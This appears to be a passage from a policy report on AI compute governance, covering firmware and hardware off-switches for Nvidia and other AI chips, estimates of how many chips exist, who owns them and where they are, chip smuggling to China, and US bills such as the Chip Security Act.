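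Less is clear about other makers' chips. Ansari considers Nvidia's system the most relevant to AI governance because its protected environment is on the accelerator itself, whereas AMD's comparable technology performs attestation mainly on the CPU. A regulator could use AMD's technology to learn what the host computer was running but might still know little about the accelerators attached to it.

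### Adding a switch through firmware

A firmware update could combine these features into a permission switch. Petrie argued in 2024 that a chip needs three things for this: a check on the firmware's signature, protection against going back to older firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. He concluded from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 appears to have all three. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* instead assumes that manufacturers would have to include the capability in future hardware.

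For a chip that Nvidia has already sold, Petrie's proposal would require the following steps:

1. Nvidia writes firmware that contains the licence check, and signs it.
2. The holder installs the new firmware.
3. The holder advances a counter inside the chip that records the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. The counter cannot go backwards, so the old, unrestricted firmware will never start again.
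4. The chip attests that it is running the new firmware and, ideally, that the counter has moved.

Step 1 depends on the maker, Nvidia. A government cannot write the firmware by itself, because the chip would reject it without Nvidia's signature. This signature requirement would protect the licence check from the chip's holder, but it also lets Nvidia refuse to add the check. The company has said that its chips should not have kill switches.

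Steps 2 and 3 depend on the holder. Gu and colleagues found that some of the H100's firmware comes bundled with Nvidia's driver, which loads it into the chip when the machine starts. This makes an update easy to distribute but also easy to refuse, because a holder can keep using the old driver. An isolated data centre would not receive the new driver unless somebody brought it in.

The holder only has to cooperate once, however. After the counter has moved, a holder who changes his mind cannot go back to the old firmware, and the chip will stop when its licences run out. A willing holder can already turn off his own chips, but he cannot currently convince a rival that he will still be unable to run them next year if the agreement has broken down. Helping with that is the main use of a firmware retrofit, so it suits a negotiated pause much better than an emergency in which some holders never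 agreed to anything.

Petrie suggests several ways to get reluctant holders to install the update. Governments could require it by law where they have the power. Elsewhere, they could offer easier approval for future chip purchases to holders who install it, or Nvidia could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives work on companies that want more chips or technical support, but not on a smuggler or a government that is preparing to leave an agreement and has all the chips it needs.

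Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Malaysian data centre operator, show what leverage the chipmaker has now. The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after the operator resisted inspections. Refusing to sell more chips can seriously hurt a growing business, but it doesn't turn off the chips the business already has.

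The chip also has to record which licences it has used, in memory that the holder cannot rewrite, so that the holder can't use the same licence twice. Petrie suggests using spare space in the chip's fuses, which can change only once, and guesses that there may be tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licences lasting about 18 days on average to get through five years. With 20 spare bits, each licence would have to last about three months, and the authority would have to wait up to that long for a chip to stop. The chip could avoid this by requesting fresh permission every time it starts, as in Petrie's embedded design, but that would complicate the system.

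Bugs are another problem. If Nvidia released a version of the new firmware with a flaw in the licence check, holders could keep exploiting it until they advanced the counter past that version, which they would not want to do. Petrie's warning about physical attacks also applies, since a holder with the right equipment might tamper with the usage meter or disable the part that halts the chip.

Older chips have fewer features that an off-switch could use. Petrie calls the necessary features relatively common, so an A100 might be able to run some version of the licence check. But it lacks the trusted execution environment that Nvidia introduced with Hopper, and Fleet Intelligence does not support it. A regulator would therefore find it much harder to confirm remotely that the holder had installed the update, and might have to send inspectors. Manufacturers also have the least commercial reason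 to develop new firmware for the oldest chips.

### Fitting equipment around existing servers

If engineers cannot change the chip itself, they can try to put controls around it, such as a tamper-evident enclosure, a sealed case that shows whether anyone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verification, which aims to ensure that large-scale cheating would be detected. Guaranteeing how a chip will be used in the future requires an enclosure that also has the self-disabling mechanism described earlier.

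Such a mechanism is much harder to add to an existing server. The FlexHEG design proposed by Petrie and colleagues could destroy an AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses on it. A chip already in use may have no circuit through which an added enclosure could do this, so engineers might have to find another way to destroy it. They would also need the holder's permission to open the server, install the guarantee processor between the chip and its connections, and seal everything up again.

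Monitoring equipment is more practical. Scher and Thiergart rate joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances as highly feasible in under two years, partly because large sites already have fences and cameras that inspectors could share. They would also point cameras at the chips inside to catch anyone removing, adding or modifying them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also mentions enclosures around servers and tamper-evident cameras, and treats protections built into the chips as a backup to them. Protections that can only reveal tampering still require random inspections.

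*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring a cluster's cables instead. Network taps on every data-carrying wire between the cluster and the outside world would compute hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data passing through. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and demand the original data, which the operator would send to a secure facility for checking. If the operator sent different data, its fingerprint would not match.

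An operator might still try to smuggle out the results of a secret training run by hiding them in the timing or metadata of messages. A separate gateway device would remove these hidden channels. The design uses passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre without any computing, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have rigged.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for materials. That is cheap by the standards of AI data centres, but it covers developing only one device, which was still a plan in June 2026. Installing taps on every cable at every large site would be a separate and probably much larger expense. The physical FlexHEG prototype mentioned earlier measures a chip's power use, so it is not a substitute for the planned device.

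A camera or network tap also cannot switch the chips off. It can make a promised shutdown believable, but if it reveals a violation, somebody must still cut the power or persuade the operator to stop.

### Which chips a switch could reach

There is no public evidence that any AI chip in use, including Nvidia's newest generation, has an off-switch that would work against an unwilling holder. The evidence is strong against hidden switches that make a chip need permission to run, and weaker against dormant ones that would stop a chip when it receives a signal. But governments could not depend on a secret stop signal for a shutdown, so plans for a global shutdown should treat chips already in use as having no off-switch.

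Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs could probably get a firmware switch if both Nvidia and the holder were willing. If Petrie's estimates are right, the work would take months, and the switch would then still work against a holder who changed his mind, unless he could physically defeat it. The H20s in China are technically in this group, but politically they are about the least likely candidates, because their owners would have to install American-signed firmware that could stop their chips, which is what the Chinese regulator was worried about.

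Google could change its own TPUs without Nvidia's agreement, but the change would count as an off-switch only if someone other than Google held the keys. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the hardware would then resist tampering by Google's own engineers.

A100s and earlier Nvidia GPUs come closest to having no feature that a shutdown could use. Some might accept an update that restricts their use, but holders would struggle to prove they had installed it, so inspectors would have to watch these chips or remove them.

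No public count shows how many chips fall into each of these groups, how many have attestation turned on, or how many holders would accept an update. The closest figure is from NVIDIA, which said in November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA did not break that total down by generation, and the total is small compared with the millions of AI chips in use.

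The claim that nobody can easily add an off-switch is therefore too strong for recent Nvidia chips but about right for the rest. If the major holders joined an agreement, retrofitting could considerably reduce the number of chips without a switch. It would not reach the chips of holders who refused, and they are the ones an off-switch is supposed to be needed for.

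## How many AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are

In early December 2026 the world had perhaps 25 million AI chips, with a combined computing power of roughly 45 million H100e. Both numbers are estimates, because there is no public register of AI chips. The true computing power could be as low as 30 million H100e or well over 60 million. As far as anyone outside the chip companies can tell, all of these chips are legacy chips.

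### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia rarely says how many chips it has sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue Nvidia has to report to shareholders. Every quarter, Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into networking (cables and switches) and compute (mostly chips and servers). Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $102.3 billion in the one that ended in January 2025, and $111 billion in the three quarters after that. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments to investors to divide each quarter's compute revenue among the chip models on sale, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price per chip.

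The price is the hard part, since big customers negotiate their own. For the Hopper generation there is a useful check, because Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hoppers outside China for $100 billion:

$100 billion ÷ 4 million chips = $25,000 per chip

That fits most press and analyst reports, which put the price of an H100 between $20,000 and $40,000. But both of Huang's numbers look rounded. Epoch AI itself attributes about $126 billion of the revenue to Hoppers, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Huang probably wouldn't have rounded 5 million down to 4 million, so Epoch AI assumes slightly higher prices, and its model estimates 4.3 million chips.

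The model is a little less accurate for Blackwell, the next generation. Huang spoke of 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon, and each chip has two. His figure therefore implies 3 million chips by October 2025, and the model's estimate of 2.54 million is about 15% lower. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hoppers or assumed too high a price for Blackwells.

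Epoch AI is most confident in its estimate of the number of Nvidia chips and least confident in its estimate for Amazon. To count Google's TPUs, it estimates what Google pays Broadcom, the company that turns Google's designs into finished chips, and divides that by an estimated price per chip. It calculates the price by adding Broadcom's margin to the cost of the parts. Amazon has disclosed some volumes of its Trainium chips. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates.

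Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for particular chips span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction from the central figure. Some of the errors should cancel in the world total, but a mistake about Nvidia's prices would not, because Nvidia makes up most of that total.

Epoch AI tries to count chips that are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. This count is close to the number of chips installed, but differs in two ways. It includes chips that owners have retired, though Epoch AI expects this to matter little while sales grow so fast. It can also include chips weeks or months before they reach a working data centre, because Nvidia often bills companies that assemble servers.

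### Why published totals run from 15 million to 44 million

The estimates differ mostly because they refer to different dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that figure to 8 January 2026. The Nvidia revenue data behind it probably covered only the period up to October 2025.

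By the spring, Epoch AI's figures implied a higher total for the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that 3.4 million Blackwells made up roughly 40% of the total at the end of 2025. At about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, that implies a total of about 21 million.

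The figure of 44 million is less certain. Using Epoch AI's data, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that more than 60 very large sites had about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. Dividing 12 million by 0.27 gives 44 million. But some of those sites were still under construction. If the 12 million includes chips that had not arrived, while the 27% covers only installed chips, 44 million is too high.

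This seems to be at least part of what happened. Epoch AI's site-by-site list from that summer shows about 9.4 million H100e running, or due to be running, by 1 July. If that was the 27% of the world total, the total was about 35 million H100e.

Projecting growth from the end of 2025 gives a similar estimate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the 20 million at the end of 2025 becomes 32 million by July 2026 and about 46 million by early December.

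| Date | World total in H100e | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Over 15 million | Epoch AI's January release |
| End of 2025 | 20 to 21 million | Google's share and the Blackwell count |
| July 2026 | 32 to 35 million | Growth since 2025, or sites already running |
| July 2026 | 44 million | Probably includes chips still to be installed |
| Early December 2026 | About 45 million | Growth since 2025 |

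The December figure assumes that growth has not slowed, but Epoch AI sees hints that it has. These are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests a lull between chip generations as the explanation. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of Rubin, its newest generation, by the end of July. An estimate based on electricity capacity is also slightly lower than the December figure. The 99 large sites that Epoch AI now covers have 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, and the biggest five average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If the rest are similar, the 99 sites hold about 17 million H100e. In September, Epoch AI estimated that its tracked sites held 44% of the world total. If that share still holds, the world total is 39 million.

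### Makers and generations

At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips provided a little under two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and Google's provided about a fifth. The figures below combine several of Epoch AI's estimates with a world total of 21 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The A100 and H20 counts come from dividing revenue by typical prices, so they are rougher than the others.

| Chips at the end of 2025 | Number | H100e | Share of world total |
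|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | About 0.9 million | 0.3 million | 1% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | About 4.3 million | 4.3 million | 20% |
| Nvidia H20 | About 1.5 million | 0.2 million | 1% |
| Nvidia Blackwell | About 3.4 million | 8.5 million | 40% |
| Google TPUs | Several million | Almost 4 million | 19% |
| Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the rest | Several million | About 4 million | 19% |

Nvidia had therefore sold about 10 million of these chips by then, and the other makers had sold several million more. About 25 million H100e have been added in 2026, mostly in more powerful chips. For example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in one quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that ratio is typical, about 10 million chips have been added in 2026. That would bring the world total to about 25 million, though the evidence is consistent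 with anything from 20 to 30 million.

A chip's generation affects how easily it could be given an off-switch. Hopper and Blackwell chips, which made up about 60% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could probably take a firmware off-switch if Nvidia and the holders cooperated. The A100 would be much harder to retrofit. It made up only about 1% of computing power, but that is still several hundred thousand chips, and a treaty concerned with the absolute number of unmonitored chips would have to account for them.

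### Owners

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, with the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips, almost 4 million of it from its own TPUs. The other four relied mainly on Nvidia chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners. The remaining share, a little under a quarter, belonged to smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave, the AI developer xAI, and many others that Epoch AI does not count separately.

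The best-known AI developers hardly appear in these figures because they mostly rent their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company. OpenAI mostly uses chips belonging to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mostly uses chips belonging to Amazon and Google. Ownership can also be complicated, since outside investors may own part of a data centre and lenders may hold its chips as collateral.

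Epoch AI's categories show fairly well whose staff run the chips. They show less about who decides what the chips compute, and they don't establish where the chips are, because American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent computing power outside China.

### Countries and smuggled chips

Bogaart and colleagues report, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72% of new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those shares would put about 32 million H100 equivalents in the United States today, between 4 and 5 million in China and 8 million everywhere else. An older Epoch AI estimate, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%, but it was based on known GPU clusters rather than trade.

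China's 10% is almost twice the share that Chinese companies own, and smuggling explains much of the difference. American export rules have kept the strongest chips from Chinese buyers, and the ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in about 466,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, with a combined computing power of about 660,000 H100e (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). That was about 3% of the world total at the time and a third of China's total. Adding it to the openly acquired chips brings China's share to roughly 9%.

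Epoch AI estimated the number from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing. The largest case involves about 80,000 chips in servers made by the American company Supermicro. Another involves Megaspeed, the operator that Nvidia stopped supplying. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Together, the allegations come to almost 300,000 H100e. Many remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

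Epoch AI also made an estimate from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of dealers that reporters had found by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The median was about 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the export side. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although both estimates use some of the same cases.

The biggest unknown is how much smuggling nobody has noticed. In an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of it is undetected. If the allegations, which cover 300,000 H100e, are all accurate, the total would be 600,000 H100e at 50% and 3 million at 90%. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, a rate based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

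Trade statistics offer some independent support for the smuggling estimate. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 to 107,000 chips, which is a good part of the estimate through Malaysia alone.

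Because of smuggling, official records list the wrong holder and the wrong country for several hundred thousand legacy chips. Smuggling does not increase the world total, because Nvidia sold these chips and Epoch AI has already counted them.

*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. If Beijing approved them, mainland China would legally gain about as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in two years.

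### How much sits in very large sites

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the 86 sites it tracks had an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The five largest now have the equivalent of 4.9 million H100 chips, or about a tenth of the world total.

| Site | Owner | Main users | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 |
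| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |

No data center in China is nearly as large as Colossus 2. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has roughly 100,000 H100e, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia is larger, with about 280,000 H100e in early 2026 and plans for 490,000 by October.

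Epoch AI finds these sites with satellite images and building permits. It is still adding large data centres to its list, so the other 56% of the world's computing power is not necessarily hidden or in small sites. But public announcements are a poor guide to where it is. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which relies mainly on companies' disclosures and published lists, found 460,904 Hoppers in working clusters on 1 July 2026, about 11% of those Nvidia had sold. It also found 41,208 A100s, perhaps 5% of those sold. Governments publish the specifications of national supercomputers, which makes them easy to count, but the much larger private fleets mostly have to be estimated. Outsiders can therefore estimate fairly well how many Hoppers exist, but they can't locate most of them.

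### Which chips count as AI-capable

These totals cover the main data-centre chips of the largest makers, starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. Many other chips can do the same arithmetic. Whether to count them depends on what a shutdown is supposed to stop, because large training runs need much more from a chip than running a finished model does.

| Group | Effect on a total of 45 million H100e | Large training runs | Running models |
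|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips from before 2022 | Adds less than 1 million | Possible but inefficient | Yes |
| Gaming GPUs | Might add 10 million | Very impractical | Yes, mainly smaller models |
| Delivered chips in storage | None, since the total includes them | Yes, once installed | Yes, once installed |
| Chips the makers have not yet sold | Adds an unknown amount | Yes, once installed | Yes, once installed |

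**Older data-centre chips** add little to the total. Nvidia's entire compute revenue for the fiscal year to January 2023 would have bought about 0.9 million A100s, or about 0.3 million H100e. Compute revenue was lower in earlier years and the chips were weaker, so those years together probably add less than a million H100e, even if every chip still works.

**Gaming GPUs** are the most numerous chips left out of the total. If 100 million fairly recent ones are in use, with a tenth of an H100's speed on average, they would add 10 million H100e, more than a fifth of the total. Both inputs are illustrative round numbers, but any realistic count would include many millions of cards in private homes.

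Most of that power is no use for training a frontier model, because gaming cards in different houses are linked only by ordinary internet connections. The cards also have little memory. Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed. Holding it in memory takes seven H100s or 21 RTX 4090s, which are top gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each.

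Smaller models fit on a single gaming GPU, and researchers use these cards a lot. Air Street Press projects about 6,600 mentions of the RTX 4090 in AI papers for 2026, compared with about 15,300 for the A100. Apple's consumer computers also appear in more of these papers than AMD's AI chips do, probably because people run models on their own machines. A ban on large training runs could safely ignore this hardware, but an attempt to stop every copy of a small model would have to cover it.

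H100e also ignores the speed of a chip's memory, which makes it a worse measure for running models than for training them. Li found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold. New chips therefore outperform old ones at this work by more than their H100e ratings indicate.

**Chips in storage** are harder to assess. The 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong are only about 1% of the world total, but many more chips are probably idle because the total is growing so fast. If it is growing 2.5-fold a year, about 9 million H100e now arrive every quarter. A three-month delay between delivery and first use would then keep about 9 million H100e, or a fifth of the total, out of service at any time. A one-month delay would idle about 3 million. Idle chips don't add to what AI companies can do today, but a shutdown has to account for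 them because they are working legacy chips that their holders could install later.

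## Whether and when new chips will carry an off-switch

As of early December 2026, no major chipmaker has announced an AI chip with an off-switch, and no government appears to require one. The closest American bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies check where exported chips are but would not give anyone the power to shut them down. If governments and chipmakers decided today to build off-switches, a firmware version might be ready around the end of 2027 and a hardware version between 2029 and 2031.

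### From a decision to a delivered chip

A new circuit has to go through every stage of a chip's development. Engineers design the circuit and simulate the whole chip with it in place. A foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then produces samples. The engineers test these and correct mistakes before mass production begins. New firmware does not have to go through a foundry.

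Chipmakers rarely publish their internal schedules, so the hardware figures below are rough, typical durations for a large modern chip. The firmware figures are Petrie's guesses from 2024.

| Stage | Hardware off-switch | Firmware off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 to 24 months | About 3 months, to a proof of concept |
| First samples from the foundry | 4 to 6 months | Not needed |
| Testing and correction | 6 to 12 months | About 3 more months, to a robust version |
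| Manufacture or roll-out | 4 to 8 months | Up to 6 more months |
| Total | 26 to 50 months | About a year |

The hardware total is close to Petrie's own estimate of two to four years, and Nvidia's public roadmap gives little reason to expect anything faster. In March 2025 Jensen Huang announced the Rubin generation for late 2026, Rubin Ultra for late 2027 and Feynman for 2028. A chip takes longer than a year to design, but Nvidia can release something new every year because several teams work on different generations in parallel. An off-switch required now would almost certainly come too late for Rubin Ultra. It might still get into Feynman if Nvidia accepted a delay. Otherwise it would have to wait for the next architecture, around 2030 if Nvidia keeps introducing one every two years.

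Design mistakes can delay a chip by months. In 2024 Nvidia discovered that a flaw in Blackwell was reducing the share of working chips, and it had to change one of the masks, the patterns that a foundry uses to print circuits. Press reports put the delay at about three months. That flaw showed up in the factory, but a flaw in an off-switch might not show up until somebody attacked it, and nobody can patch a circuit after the chip has left the factory.

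Setting up the signing keys could take longer than designing the circuits. In Petrie's embedded design, the public keys that check licences are part of the circuit, so the parties would have to decide who holds the matching private keys, generate them and store the backups before the foundry made its masks. A two-year dispute between the United States and China over the keys would delay production by as long. Engineers could avoid the delay by putting the public keys in fuses that the manufacturer sets at the end of production, but that would give attackers one more thing to tamper with. The licensing service also has to be working before the first customer plugs in a chip, because each chip starts with an allowance of zero.

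An off-switch in firmware is much easier to change after release than one built into hardware. Nvidia could issue the first version with a provisional set of keys and replace them in a signed update once governments had agreed. Firmware can also add the switch to some chips that customers already own, which new hardware cannot do. But a holder with good equipment could defeat a firmware switch more easily, so the quicker option is also the least useful against a hostile state.

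### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised text at some length. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training who supports the bill and wants it to be stricter.

The committee's text covers advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for checking whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce would decide which kind to require, and the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify, so the Act could take full effect without changes to any chip.

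Rehman's comparison with the original bill shows how far the deadlines have slipped:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 text | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
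| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

These are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. Rehman suspects that lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's main trade body, explains the longer periods, but offers no direct evidence.

The stronger mechanisms would be the natural place for an off-switch, but the bill seems to exclude one. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause from a 2025 version. The clause bars anyone from reading the law as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing means location restriction, which would turn a location check into an off-switch.

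The Action Fund overstates this by calling it an explicit prohibition of kill switches. The quoted words limit what the government can demand under this law. They would not stop Nvidia from building a switch voluntarily, or Congress from requiring one in another law.

The bill is also limited to foreign countries. Even if it allowed Commerce to require an off-switch, the nearly three-quarters of new computing power that stays in the United States would probably be exempt. Google's TPUs in American data centres, for example, would not be covered.

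### The defence bill and the next proposal

Congress usually passes an annual defence bill, so measures that might not pass alone have a better chance as part of it. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version includes the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The year before, Nvidia led a successful campaign, backed by the White House, to remove a different chip measure from that year's bill. This time, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the additions shortly before questioning Nvidia's Jensen Huang about the diversion of chips to China.

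The final text appeared on 8 December 2026 as the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the relevant part as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. As of 9 December the bill was not yet law, but the House could vote within days. Negotiators may have changed the March deadlines or the clause on kill switches. They did soften the MATCH Act, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official.

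The companion measures would restrict sales to China. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing condemned a plan that could put all three measures into the defence bill as early as July.

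A separate Commerce Department rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is already in force. It requires export licences for chips going to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and meets certain reporting requirements. Unlike the licences in Petrie's designs, an export licence only permits a shipment and has no effect on a chip after it arrives.

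Congress may next consider something closer to an off-switch. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The licence would be verified before the chip could connect. It isn't clear from this description whether an unlicensed chip would stop computing or only be unable to join a network, which would be a much weaker restriction.

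The Chip Security Act took 19 months to go from introduction to the final defence bill. If Foster introduced his bill in January 2027 and it took equally long, Congress would pass it around August 2028. If Nvidia started work only then, it would have firmware switches by about August 2029 and hardware switches between October 2030 and October 2032. A chipmaker could start before the bill passes, but it has little reason to if it opposes the law.

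### Tracking and what Nvidia said about it

Location verification cannot serve as an off-switch in the meantime because, as the Action Fund itself stresses, it cannot stop a chip. It only locates the chip to within about 50 miles.

The information may still be worth having. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, would help enforce export controls at "a feasible but non-trivial cost". The report says the system is likely to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that the method has serious shortcomings that policymakers have neglected. In a shutdown, a lead would be useful if it brought an inspector to a building where somebody could cut the power.

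The SIA told Congress in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that in technical discussions, representatives of Nvidia, an SIA member, reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Newsroom America, which summarised the interview, notes that the reported remark went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly.

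Foster has a stake in the issue, but Nvidia's later decision to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence supports his account. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg, which described the wider programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also reports working prototypes of signal-based verification on H100s.

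None of this shows that Nvidia has privately accepted an off-switch, since Foster's account is about tracking. The SIA's word "untested" fits an off-switch far better than tracking, because the hardware designs do not yet have working prototypes. Testing would also matter more for an off-switch, since a bug could stop a customer's data centre instead of producing a false location report.

### The objections to building off-switches

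NVIDIA has made the fullest case against kill switches, in the same post that denied its chips have any. Its main argument is that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure can bring down a system, and a kill switch deliberately adds a single point of failure. NVIDIA says this would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It adds that GPUs run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

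Petrie's choice of expiring permission partly addresses this. A thief who steals the signing key for a stop-signal switch can halt other people's chips, whereas the key for a permission switch only lets the thief keep chips running. To cause a blackout, an attacker would have to disable the licensing service and keep it down until the licences ran out.

The number of chips an outage would stop depends on how long the licences last. Suppose each lasts 90 days, expiry dates are spread evenly and nobody can renew early. A seven-day outage would then stop about 8% (7/90) of the chips. If the licences lasted only seven days, it would stop all of them. Letting holders of 90-day licences renew when 30 days remain would protect everyone against outages shorter than a month, but the authority might have to wait the full 90 days for a shutdown to take effect. Longer licences therefore protect better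 against outages but delay a deliberate shutdown, and better engineering can't entirely remove that conflict.

A law could cover only powerful data-centre chips, which today would leave most of NVIDIA's examples, such as the scanners and radar systems, unaffected. It would affect more of them if hospitals and airports came to rely on AI models running in those data centres.

Advocates of the Chip Security Act do not defend off-switches, so they do not make these replies. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware and says it agrees. This is shrewd politics, but it means one of the main groups promoting chip security in Congress has already conceded the argument that supporters of a future off-switch bill would have to win.

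NVIDIA also warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". The H20 dispute supports this, since Chinese officials summoned the company on suspicion alone. Two trade groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association, worry that even tracking chips would make American chipmakers less competitive.

The Action Fund replies that tracking would increase exports. In the group's view, without tracking the United States must either refuse to sell to countries where smuggling is likely or accept that chips will be smuggled to China. If it could verify where chips were, it could sell more of them to trusted partners. This argument is reasonable for tracking but less convincing for an off-switch, because a customer who knows that Washington can switch off its chips may prefer fewer chips that nobody can switch off.

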